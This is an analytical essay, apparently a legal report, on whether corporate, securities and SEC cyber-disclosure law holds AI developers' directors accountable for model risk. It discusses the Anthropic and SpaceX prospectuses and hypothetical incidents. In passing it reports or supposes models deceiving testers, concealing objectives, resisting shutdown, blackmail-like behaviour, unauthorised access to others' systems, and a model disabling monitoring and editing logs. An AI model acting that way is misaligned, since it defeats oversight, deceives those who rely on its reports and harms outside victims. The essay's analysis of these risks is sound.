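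Texas went further in May 2025 with Senate Bill 29, which lets a listed Texas company set a minimum stake, up to 3% of its stock, for shareholders who bring derivative suits. In Delaware, a single share is enough for an ordinary derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $30 billion of stock, which would exclude almost everyone except insiders and the largest fund managers. Tesla, which Elon Musk also runs, adopted the full 3% within days of the law's passage.

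SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so it has the same option. Whether an ordinary investor could bring an oversight claim over xAI's models depends first on whether SpaceX's charter or bylaws set a threshold, and then on what its directors knew.

The Texas law also protects directors of listed companies unless a shareholder can prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Delaware already requires bad faith for an oversight claim, which limits the difference between the two states. Directors who deliberately avoided seeing test results might have committed intentional misconduct, but Texas courts have decided far fewer oversight cases than Delaware's, so the outcome would be harder to predict.

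California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and federal securities law apply to a developer wherever it is incorporated, so reincorporating in Texas does not exempt it. The move mainly affects whether shareholders can hold the directors accountable for a breach.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

British and Australian directors can be liable for carelessness about model risk even without bad faith. Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. Courts measure a director against what anyone in that role should know, and raise the standard for a director who has greater expertise. A former AI researcher on a British board would therefore have to understand more of a safety report than a retired banker would. British law also voids any provision that exempts directors from liability for negligence, so a company cannot adopt the kind of charter clause that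 Delaware allows.

Australia's equivalent is section 180(1) of the Corporations Act 2001. Blycha and colleagues cite *ASIC v Healey* (2011), among other cases, for the rule that directors cannot rely on ignorance of something that reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The plaintiff, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, is a regulator that can sue careless directors without waiting for a shareholder to act. Penalties include fines, compensation orders and disqualification from running companies.

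These duties do not require directors to eliminate risk. Australian law protects informed business judgments, so a board that identified a danger, adopted controls and accepted the remaining risk would usually be protected. Blycha and colleagues argue that a board that did none of this has made no judgment for the law to protect.

If a board's safety committee meets twice a year and reads a thin summary, its directors are probably not liable in Delaware. A court in Britain or Australia would ask whether a reasonable director of a company selling such dangerous models would have asked for more, and it could well find that they would have.

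In practice, the stricter standard applies to few of the relevant directors. Google DeepMind has a British company whose directors are subject to section 174, but Alphabet's board in California is not. As in Delaware, directors owe these duties to the company, so someone harmed by a model could not use them to sue. The duties may also be rarely enforced. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about companies that adopt AI, says this of the related duty to act in a company's best interests.

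## When must investors be told about a model risk?

A developer whose shares trade on a US exchange must tell investors a fact about its models only if the fact is material and a specific duty requires the company to disclose it. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. The duty usually comes from a rule about what a particular filing must contain, or from an earlier statement that would mislead people without the missing fact. When a company sells shares to the public, its directors also become personally responsible for the contents of the prospectus, which they are legally expected to have checked.

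### What makes a fact material

The definition of a material fact comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a takeover. National Industries had bought about a third of TSC's voting shares and wanted to acquire its assets. A TSC shareholder complained that the papers for the vote on the deal left out facts about how much control National already had. The Court held that an omitted fact is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would have mattered to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. Put another way, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test that would have covered anything a shareholder *might* consider important, because companies afraid of lawsuits would then overwhelm shareholders with trivial information.

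*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the same definition to securities fraud and dealt with events that may never happen. Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was talking to Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price that the merger brought. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company. A takeover is so significant for a small company that even early talks might be material.

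Most serious model risks also combine a low probability with a very large magnitude. Basic's managers could judge the odds of a merger from how their talks were going, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Even people who work for the same developer can disagree enormously about it.

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that reports of harm can be material to investors even if they are not statistically significant. Matrixx sold a nasal cold remedy, Zicam, that brought in about 70% of its revenue. Doctors and patients reported that some users had lost their sense of smell, while the company was forecasting strong growth. Matrixx argued that there were too few reports to be material. The Court reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant,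 so investors may reasonably care about it too. It added that a handful of bad reports is not always enough, and that courts have to look at their source, content and context.

A developer therefore could not treat a test result as immaterial just because its model deceived the testers in only three of a thousand runs. A court would consider who ran the test, how realistic it was, and how much of the company's revenue depended on the model.

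### A worked example

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading, according to Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. Suppose that a company of that size learns of a 2% chance that one of its models will cause a disaster, and that the disaster would remove a fifth of the company's value. (Both figures are invented.) The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

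0.02 × 0.20 × $1.5 trillion = $6 billion, or 0.4% of the company's value

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Chance of the event | Value lost if it happens | Expected loss | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $300 billion | $0.6 billion | 0.04% |
| 2% | $300 billion | $6 billion | 0.4% |
| 10% | $300 billion | $30 billion | 2% |
| 1% | $1.5 trillion (everything) | $15 billion | 1% |

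At 0.4%, the company's lawyers have a reasonable argument for not telling investors. SEC staff accept 5% as a rough starting point for judging whether an accounting error matters. Share prices also move by more than 0.4% for no obvious reason. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its share price fell about 13%, from $111.50 at the opening trade to $97.17 at the close, according to figures in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

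The case for disclosure is at least as strong. Under the same SEC guidance, no percentage alone determines whether something is material. *Basic* requires courts to weigh probability against magnitude, which is a looser test than multiplying them. A certain bill for $6 billion and a one-in-fifty chance of losing $300 billion have the same expected cost, but many investors would pay a lot to avoid the second. Analysts also ask about this kind of danger. *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Lauricella's interview with a PitchBook analyst for Morningstar before Anthropic listed, included models going rogue among the challenges facing the company.

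Materiality also depends on what investors already believe. If they all assume a 2% chance, a statement confirming it adds little to the total mix of information. If new tests then raise the company's own estimate to 10%, the expected loss grows by $24 billion, and that increase is new information to investors. So a specific, surprising result about a company's main product is much more likely to be material than the general possibility that AI could be dangerous.

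The calculation includes only shareholders' losses. An accident that killed a thousand people might cost a developer less than losing its largest customer, and by this measure the loss of the customer would be more important to disclose.

### When silence is lawful

A company can lawfully withhold even a material fact from investors for a time. Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, prohibits false statements and statements that mislead because they leave something out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that it does not prohibit silence that makes no statement misleading.

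A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids in tanks, including a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil used by ships. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit that would sharply reduce demand for it. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings, and when it announced in early 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41%. An investor argued that SEC rules had required the company to disclose the limit as a known trend, and that breaking those rules was fraud. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits half-truths but not pure silence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference by comparing a child who tells his parents only that he had dessert, when he ate a whole cake, with one who tells them nothing.

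A listed company's annual report must describe the material factors that make its shares risky, and its quarterly reports must update them. Some events also require a Form 8-K between regular reports. The SEC can act against a company that leaves out required information, but under *Macquarie*, investors who lost money cannot sue for fraud over that omission alone.

Suppose a developer discovers in March that its new model can switch off the software that monitors it. The company has said nothing in public about monitoring, and its next report is due in May. People who buy shares in April probably have no claim. But if an executive tells a conference in April that the company's monitoring catches misbehaviour reliably, those buyers may have a good claim.

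AI developers are more exposed to such claims than a company that rents out storage tanks, because they publish so much about safety. In *Matrixx*, the Supreme Court noted that companies can limit what they must disclose by limiting what they say, which gives developers worried about liability a reason to publish less.

Vague boasts generally don't create liability, because no reasonable investor relies on them, but claims about what a product can do may. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports a ruling by Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery in a dispute about inflated claims for an AI product. A company that falsely presents its AI as a working product to attract investment could be liable for fraud. It seems the same could apply to a company that falsely claims a safeguard works.

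An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it; carelessness is not enough. Investors often sue individuals alongside the company. The complaint described in *In re Walgreens Boots Alliance Securities Litigation* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) names six people and includes a separate count under section 20(a), which covers the liability of those who control a company that commits fraud. But a director who did not know about a test result, and had no glaring reason to suspect it, is unlikely to be liable under Rule 10b-5. Like the oversight duty, the rule is more lenient towards directors who merely failed to ask than towards those who knew.

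### The CVS ruling

A case about the pharmacy and insurance group CVS shows how a company can tell a half-truth about AI without mentioning AI. Investors allege that CVS attributed its results to ordinary business strengths when much of the money came from refusing to pay for care. BLB&G, a law firm that represents investors, describes an allegation that CVS secretly used algorithms to reject requests for expensive care after hospital stays because of cost, not medical need. CVS denies this and blames the aftermath of the pandemic, which it says affected other insurers too (Mealey's, *Insurer Says COVID Fallout, Not AI Scheme, Behind Securities’ Class Allegations*, 2025).

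On 27 August 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett of the federal court in Manhattan let part of the suit, *Nixon v. CVS Health*, go ahead. BFA (2026), another of the investors' law firms, quotes her finding that CVS's use of AI and of prior authorisation (making patients get the insurer's approval before treatment) produced "a whopping $1.1 billion in savings". CVS had meanwhile attributed its success mainly to other factors. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that she trimmed the claims but allowed those based on "actionable half-truths".

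Under *Macquarie*, CVS could have said nothing about its algorithms without committing this kind of fraud. Instead, it allegedly chose to explain its profits and left out much of the reason for them. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it credited its growth to customers' trust in its safeguards while knowing that most of the growth came from a loosely restricted product that its safety staff wanted to withdraw.

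The ruling came early in the case, and nobody has yet proved that CVS misled anyone. CVS is also a company that uses AI, and the omitted fact concerned a source of profit. If a company had omitted a danger, the court would face the harder question of how likely that danger was.

A reassurance can also be a half-truth. Mondaq's *Southern District of New York Grants Motion to Dismiss Securities Class Action* describes a company that told investors an investigation was "linked to a small number of contracts and customers". The court considered this misleading because the company left out how much those accounts mattered financially. A developer that said an incident had affected "only a few customers" would have the same problem if those were its biggest customers.

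### Warning about something that has already happened

Companies often warn investors about events that could happen, such as hackers stealing data or regulators imposing a fine. Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, make such a warning legally risky if the event has already happened.

In March 2018, Google staff found that a software bug had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, for about three years. Lawyers warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those factors described privacy problems only as a possibility. Newspapers found out about the bug in October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit revived the investors' suit, holding that a warning that treats dangers as only possible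 can mislead if some of them have already happened. The court reached this conclusion even though Google had fixed the bug. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court went further in 2023 in a case against Facebook. The company's annual report for 2016 warned that someone could improperly obtain users' data, although Facebook allegedly knew by then that Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the episode had not yet hurt its business when it filed the report. The court held that the warning could still mislead, because it presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but then dismissed the case without deciding it.

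The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal judges in California, where Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all have their headquarters. The Sixth Circuit took a different view in a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that risk warnings are about the future and are not meant to tell investors what is going wrong now. That view has some merit, because a company that had to list every past mishap beside every warning would produce an unreadable document.

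It is not obvious when an alignment failure has "already happened". If a model breaks into a stranger's computer, a warning that models could do so is plainly out of date. If a model deceives its testers in a laboratory exercise designed to tempt it, the developer could argue that the exercise revealed a risk and that nothing has gone wrong yet. An investor could answer that the risk was deception, and that the model had already deceived people. The cases about data breaches do not resolve this, because companies do not stage data breaches to find out whether they would happen.

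### Section 11 and the duty to investigate

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC, consisting mainly of the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought those shares sue if the statement contained a material falsehood, or omitted a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep it from being misleading. *Macquarie* therefore does not protect a company here, and the Supreme Court noted the contrast.

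The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Every director at the time is also liable, unless the director proves a defence usually called due diligence. For most of the document, directors must show that they made a reasonable investigation and, as a result, believed on reasonable grounds that the statements were true and complete. The standard of reasonableness is the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property.

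This is far closer to a duty to know than anything in Delaware law:

| | Oversight duty (Delaware) | Section 11 (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a director liable | Bad faith | A material misstatement or omission, without a reasonable investigation |
| Who has to prove the director's state of mind or effort | The shareholder | The director |
| Is honest ignorance a defence? | Usually | Only after a reasonable investigation |
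| Can a charter clause excuse carelessness? | Carelessness is not enough for liability anyway | No |
| When it applies | All the time | When the registration statement takes effect |

The classic case is *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968). BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in 1961 with a prospectus that overstated its sales and orders, and went bankrupt the following year. One outside director, a banker named Auslander, had joined the board about a month before the sale. He had asked around about the company's reputation and accepted its officers' assurances, but had not checked the prospectus. The court held him liable because a prudent person would not put money into an important matter on the word of near-strangers. It also held two of the founders liable, although they had little education and may not have understood the prospectus. The court was hardest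 on a director who was also the company's lawyer and had drafted the registration statement. He did not have to audit the accounts, but he should have read the contracts and minutes instead of accepting managers' answers about them.

WorldCom, a telephone company, sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001 and then collapsed in an accounting fraud. It had hidden running costs by recording them as investments. The banks that sold the bonds argued that they had relied on audited accounts. In 2004, Judge Denise Cote refused to dismiss the claims against them, because WorldCom's reported costs were so far below its rivals' that a jury might think a careful reader would have asked why. She later also refused to dismiss the claim against the former chairman. Twelve former outside directors settled and paid nearly $25 million of their own money.

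In *WorldCom*, a red flag only had to be something that would make a prudent person ask questions, whereas in the second Boeing case it had to be so clear that directors who ignored it must have been acting in bad faith. A yearly report that a known safety problem was not improving did not meet that Delaware standard, but it might well defeat a due diligence defence if the prospectus described the problem as under control.

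Directors can also face liability for statements of opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, such as that it never consulted a lawyer. By analogy, a developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are effective" implies that somebody has tested them.

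Suppose a developer's prospectus states that its models have never tried to disable monitoring. A report by the safety team describes a model that did, but nobody has shown the report to the board. Under the oversight duty, an investor would have to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. Under section 11, the directors would have to explain what they did to check the statement. A director who asked only the chief executive would be in a position rather like Auslander's. A director who read the safety team's recent reports and asked the head of the team whether anything in them contradicted the prospectus would have a good defence, even if the head had lied.

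Directors have an easier defence for passages that an outside expert has formally approved, such as audited accounts. They need only show that they had no reasonable ground to doubt those passages. A description of how a model behaves would not normally qualify unless an outside evaluator agreed to be named in the registration statement as the responsible expert, and few evaluators would want the resulting liability.

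Section 11 covers only what was true when the registration statement took effect, so it does not require a director to learn about a capability that appears a month later. Buyers must be able to trace their shares to the offering, and their maximum recovery is measured from the offering price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, so someone who paid $97 on the first day and saw the price fall to $70 could claim at most $13 a share, and all buyers together could recover no more than the offering's total price of $81.3 billion. Outside directors who did not know about a misstatement generally pay only in proportion to their fault, and insurance usually covers them. The law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid out of their own pockets.

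### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's directors at the time its registration statement took effect are responsible for it under section 11. The company first published the statement on 26 October 2026. In the sentence that attracted most attention, it states that people within the company, other researchers and others have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

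Other passages are more specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. An investor weighing probability against magnitude would want to know this, because the company bears any losses that insurers don't cover.

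Anthropic also discloses things that have already happened. ABC News quotes its admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which is how a careful lawyer would word it after the Alphabet and Facebook rulings. ABC News also quotes its admission that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully assist people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. According to Direct Message News, Anthropic reports that its models have attempted to resist shutdown and have shown "behavior resembling blackmail" in tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that the company disclosed that four of its models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

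These passages carry different legal risks for the directors. It would be very hard to prove false a statement that people have raised concerns about extinction, but a reassurance is much easier to test. Mills reports that Anthropic said it found no evidence that the four models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Nothing suggests that this statement is wrong, but if Anthropic's own records contained such evidence, each director would have to show that they had made a reasonable investigation, which would obviously include asking to see the internal review.

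The warning about measuring alignment could be harder to defend. If staff had already found by November that their measurements were less reliable, the phrase "may decline" would resemble Alphabet's warning about a privacy problem it already had. A prudent director would have asked staff about this. The warning also affects the company's other statements about its models' intentions, because directors cannot verify what their own researchers have trouble measuring. Section 11 requires directors to make a reasonable effort, so they could still rely on the best available tests, provided that the prospectus disclosed how reliable those tests were.

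### Unusually frank, or understated?

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus treats existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, makes alignment sound like an ordinary engineering problem, and is mostly repetitive boilerplate. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus counts harm to the public only where it might cost Anthropic money. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to publish a second document on the risks to the public.

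Mills calls the same document "an unusually candid warning". Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, according to the Axios chart that accompanies Mills's article. Length is weak evidence of candour, because lawyers add warnings to protect the company, but the admissions about blackmail, circumvented safeguards and weapons are specific and unflattering, unlike the standard warnings about competition and key staff. *The State of AI*, a website, argues that they deserve to be taken seriously because Anthropic is legally liable for what its prospectus says, whereas its earlier talk of catastrophe carried little risk for the company and even helped its brand.

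Mowshowitz's point about the passive voice has some legal merit. "Concerns have been raised" attributes the fear to unnamed people. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a director, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September, after one Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%. If Amodei holds that view, a sentence saying only that some people are concerned is arguably a half-truth about what management believes. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 10% to 25% chance of losing everything is, on a crude calculation, an expected loss of $150 billion to $375 billion, which would be material under any test.

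An investor would probably still lose that argument. Amodei made his estimate publicly and the press has often repeated it, so it was already part of the total mix of information available to investors. It also concerns AI in general, not only Anthropic's models. Securities law is much better suited to mid-sized disasters, such as a model that ruins a large customer, than to the worst form of the danger Amodei described, which would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

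Chakravorti's criticism applies to the law rather than to Anthropic's prospectus. A prospectus exists to tell buyers of shares what might happen to their money, and Anthropic's does. He is right that harm to outsiders can eventually reach shareholders through lawsuits or new regulation, and where that is likely, the law already treats the harm as material. Securities law gives the company no reason to disclose harm to victims who could never make it pay.

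Despite the warnings, the shares closed 17% above the offering price on the first day. Investors may have thought the risks unimportant, or they may have known about them for years and already allowed for them.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX published its prospectus in May 2026, and the AI warnings that drew attention were about legal trouble over its chatbot, Grok. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, describes "unvarnished disclosures" about Grok's legal and regulatory risks. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company warned of content that people might view as exploitative, abusive or discriminatory. SpaceX also disclosed official inquiries into sexualised images, including images of children. Like Anthropic, it said that a danger it warned of had already come true. It said it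 could lose access to some markets because of the inquiries, "which has occurred in the past", as quoted by Satter, Wang and Dastin.

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 38 pages of risk factors among more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, and 93 among 335 in Anthropic's. The comparison is slightly unfair to SpaceX, whose filing also has to cover rockets and satellites. But SpaceX's warnings about inquiries into offensive images concern a familiar kind of corporate problem, with regulators, fines and precedents, whereas Anthropic warns of concealed objectives and failing measurements, dangers that perhaps no regulator has noticed yet and that investors could hardly discover for themselves.

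OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential. Under SEC rules, the company must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Its directors have no liability under section 11 until the registration statement takes effect. If OpenAI sells shares privately before then, Rule 10b-5 prohibits it from deceiving the buyers about its models. But a buyer who sued would have to prove that the deception was knowing or reckless, and the directors would not have to show that they had investigated anything.

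## Do the cyber incident disclosure rules cover what a model does?

In 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents to the events that listed companies must report within days on a Form 8-K. The requirement took effect that December. It now applies to Anthropic and SpaceX as well as Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, but not to OpenAI, which is still private.

### A deadline that starts with a decision

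Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to describe the material aspects of an incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact. The company must file the report within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, regardless of when it discovered the incident.

A company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay", because it could otherwise postpone the disclosure deadline by postponing the decision. In the release that accompanied the rules, the SEC (2023) gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as putting off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or changing response procedures to give the company longer. A company also cannot always wait for a full investigation. If intruders have reached its "crown jewels", it may already know enough to decide.

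The ordinary definition of materiality applies, with no fixed financial threshold. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, reminded companies that they can't consider financial effects alone. According to Baker McKenzie's *SEC clarifies cybersecurity incident reporting under Item 1.05 on Form 8-K*, he told them to weigh other effects too, including those on reputation and competitiveness.

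The US Attorney General can delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, with an extension of another 30 and, in extraordinary national security cases, a further 60. After that, the SEC can grant more time. A foreign government's theft of a powerful model might well qualify for a delay.

As with incident reports under California's SB 53, no deadline applies until the company discovers the incident, and Item 1.05 does not require it to look for incidents. The SEC also gave Item 1.05 a limited safe harbour, so investors can't sue for fraud merely because a company failed to file on time.

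### What a company must disclose about its board

Regulation S-K is the SEC's list of what annual reports and other filings must contain. Item 106 requires a company to describe each year how its board oversees risks from cybersecurity threats. The company must name any committee responsible and explain how the board or committee learns about those risks. It must also describe management's role.

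Item 106 does not require the board to know anything. If the directors never discuss cybersecurity, the company complies by describing their oversight truthfully. The SEC dropped a proposal to make companies disclose how often their boards discuss the subject. It also dropped a proposal to make them disclose any cybersecurity expertise their directors had, having concluded that directors with broad experience of managing risk can often oversee cybersecurity without being specialists. That proposal would not have required directors to have such expertise.

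The yearly description still puts some pressure on boards. A majority of the directors must sign the annual report, and few would want to sign one admitting that they hear nothing about cybersecurity. In the American Bankers Association's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five finance trade groups complain that companies have adopted internal processes to suit Item 106 and have copied one another's descriptions. Their complaint is evidence that a disclosure rule can change what boards do, or at least what companies claim their boards do. If an annual report described quarterly briefings and the minutes showed none, a shareholder suing the directors in Delaware would have evidence of both a misleading statement and a reporting system that existed only on paper.

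Item 106 is poorly suited to model risk because it covers only cybersecurity threats, which it defines as possible unauthorised events on or through a company's systems that may harm those systems or the information in them. Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company, due in early 2027, will have to explain how its directors learn about such threats, but no comparable rule will require it to explain how they learn about tests of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. Another item requires companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk generally, but a developer could probably comply without mentioning its models.

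### The definition, phrase by phrase

Item 1.05 applies only to a "cybersecurity incident", a term that Item 106 defines in one long sentence.

The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident begins with "an unauthorized occurrence". The SEC generally treats accidents as unauthorised, and gives the example of a company that exposes its customers' data by mistake. Applying the definition to an AI model therefore does not require deciding whether the model is capable of malice. The definition does not specify whose authorisation counts, but the natural reading is the company's own.

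The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", so a company must consider small events together if they are connected. The trade groups object that it is unclear what makes events "related". If a hundred copies of one model each took a small forbidden step for the same reason, engineers would see the steps as related, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise.

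The occurrence must be "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems". A registrant is a company that files reports with the SEC. Its information systems include those it uses but doesn't own, because otherwise it could avoid the rule by renting all its computers. The systems must support the registrant's own operations, so a customer's network normally doesn't count, even if the developer's model is working there.

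The definition also requires that the occurrence "jeopardizes" something. Many companies asked the SEC to limit the definition to actual harm, but the SEC refused. It pointed out that the theft of intellectual property may cost a company nothing at first, even though the company can foresee the loss when the thief sells it.

Finally, the danger must be to the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the systems of "a registrant", or of the information stored on them. Information is confidential if the wrong people can't see it, has integrity if nobody has improperly altered it, and is available if it can be used when needed. This requirement excludes most model risk, because a biological weapon endangers people, and an attack on a hospital endangers the hospital's computers rather than the registrant's.

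If the hospital's owner is also a listed company, an investor might argue that a developer whose model attacked the hospital literally meets the definition, because the definition refers to the systems of "a registrant" and the hospital's owner is one too. A court would probably reject this argument. The SEC described Item 1.05 as covering incidents that companies "experience", and that word doesn't naturally describe what a company's model does to somebody else.

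### Four hypothetical cases

| What happens | Is it a cybersecurity incident for the developer? | Must the developer report it under Item 1.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy the weights of its best model | Yes | Almost certainly |
| A model disables monitoring software on the developer's servers and edits the logs | Probably | Only if material, which it often would not be |
| A model uses the developer's servers to break into a stranger's network | Only if it also endangers the developer's own systems | Usually not |
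| A test shows that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon | No | No |

Stolen weights are close to the SEC's example of stolen intellectual property. The developer can still sell access to the model, but the weights are no longer confidential, and a competitor could use them to offer the same product for less. The rules apply whether the weights were on the developer's own machines or a cloud provider's. The investors' loss makes the theft reportable, so a developer could in theory treat the theft of an old, unprofitable model as immaterial even if the thieves planned to use it for weapons.

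The tampering model has made the logs inaccurate and stopped the monitoring from working, which jeopardises both integrity and availability. The developer's best argument is that it had authorised the model to edit files on those servers, but that looks weak. A bookkeeper has permission to use the accounts but not to falsify them, and the SEC's treatment of accidents suggests that permission to use a system does not cover everything that happens on it. The result changes if the developer set up an isolated exercise and invited the model to try tampering, because it then authorised the attempt, much as a company authorises the security consultants it hires to break in.

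Most tampering would still go unreported because it would not be material. Engineers might, for example, restore the logs within an hour at no noticeable cost. The tampering may be an alarming sign of how the model will behave later, but Item 1.05 concerns the impact of the incident itself. Deciding whether to report would be harder if the developer sold the same model to banks on the promise that it never interferes with monitoring, because the damage to the developer's reputation could then be material.

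The third case is the hardest, and it stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when it happened with several developers' models. The attack is "conducted through" the developer's systems and is plainly unauthorised, but the systems it jeopardises belong to the victim. If the victim is a listed company, it may have to report the break-in, while the developer files nothing.

The developer could still fall within the rule if the model first had to defeat a security control on the developer's network to reach the internet. That step is an incident on the developer's own systems, and the break-in that followed is arguably part of the same series of related occurrences. On that reading, the developer would have to consider the lawsuits and lost customers from the whole episode. The argument for reporting is much weaker if the developer had left the connection open by mistake, because the model would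 have had no control to defeat. The duty to report could therefore depend on whether the developer had secured the connection, even if the model did exactly the same thing to the victim in both cases.

A dangerous capability found in testing is outside the definition of a cyber incident because the test was authorised and endangered no system. Item 106 partly covers one such capability, skill at breaking into networks. A model that works inside the developer's network and could break through its defences could cause a future incident there, so the annual report should cover the company's process for managing that risk if it is material. The same reasoning does not apply to a model's knowledge of biology, which does not threaten the developer's computers.

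### What other filings could cover

A developer can report any event voluntarily under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, which is for news that no other item requires companies to report. There is little evidence that companies would use it for model risk. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all of them concerned commercial matters, such as licensing agreements and financial results. The sample ends before Anthropic and SpaceX listed, but it includes many companies that had AI risks to disclose and no obligation to disclose them quickly.

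A developer may have to report the consequences of an event even if it doesn't have to report the event itself. If its largest customer cancels a material contract because a model attacked the customer, the developer must report the cancellation on Form 8-K. If the victim sues, the developer may have to disclose the lawsuit in its next quarterly report. Under Regulation FD, a company that tells a few analysts about a material test result must also tell the public.

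An AI developer is most likely to disclose a dangerous capability in the risk factors of an annual or quarterly report, which can be late. When the SEC decided against leaving cyber incidents to periodic reports, it gave the example of two companies that suffer similar incidents at opposite ends of a quarter and disclose them at about the same time, one of them months after it knew. A developer that finds a dangerous capability early in a quarter can also wait for the next report, unless its earlier statements have become misleading.

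### The campaign to rescind the rules

On 22 May 2025 the five trade groups filed a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* asking the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. In a letter of 10 April 2026 they repeated the request and also asked the SEC to rescind Item 106.

The groups object mainly to the timing. A bank may have to announce an attack while it is still going on, which can alert other criminals and take staff away from stopping it. Banks already make confidential reports under at least ten federal requirements, and the groups argue that confidential reporting helps the government coordinate a defence, while publicity undermines that coordination. They consider the Attorney General's power to delay a disclosure too narrow and too cumbersome to help within four business days. They also say that extortionists have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay.

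The trade groups are partly right about the confusion. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had used Item 1.05 by February 2025, and many of the early reports stated that the incident had no material impact, even though the item is meant for material incidents. Gerding then told companies to use Item 8.01 for immaterial ones. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that of 41 companies reporting incidents since April 2024, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05. Companies seem to have been following Gerding's instructions, though the trade groups cite a similar shift as a sign that Item 1.05 is unnecessary. Voluntary reports of minor incidents don't show that companies would volunteer the serious ones.

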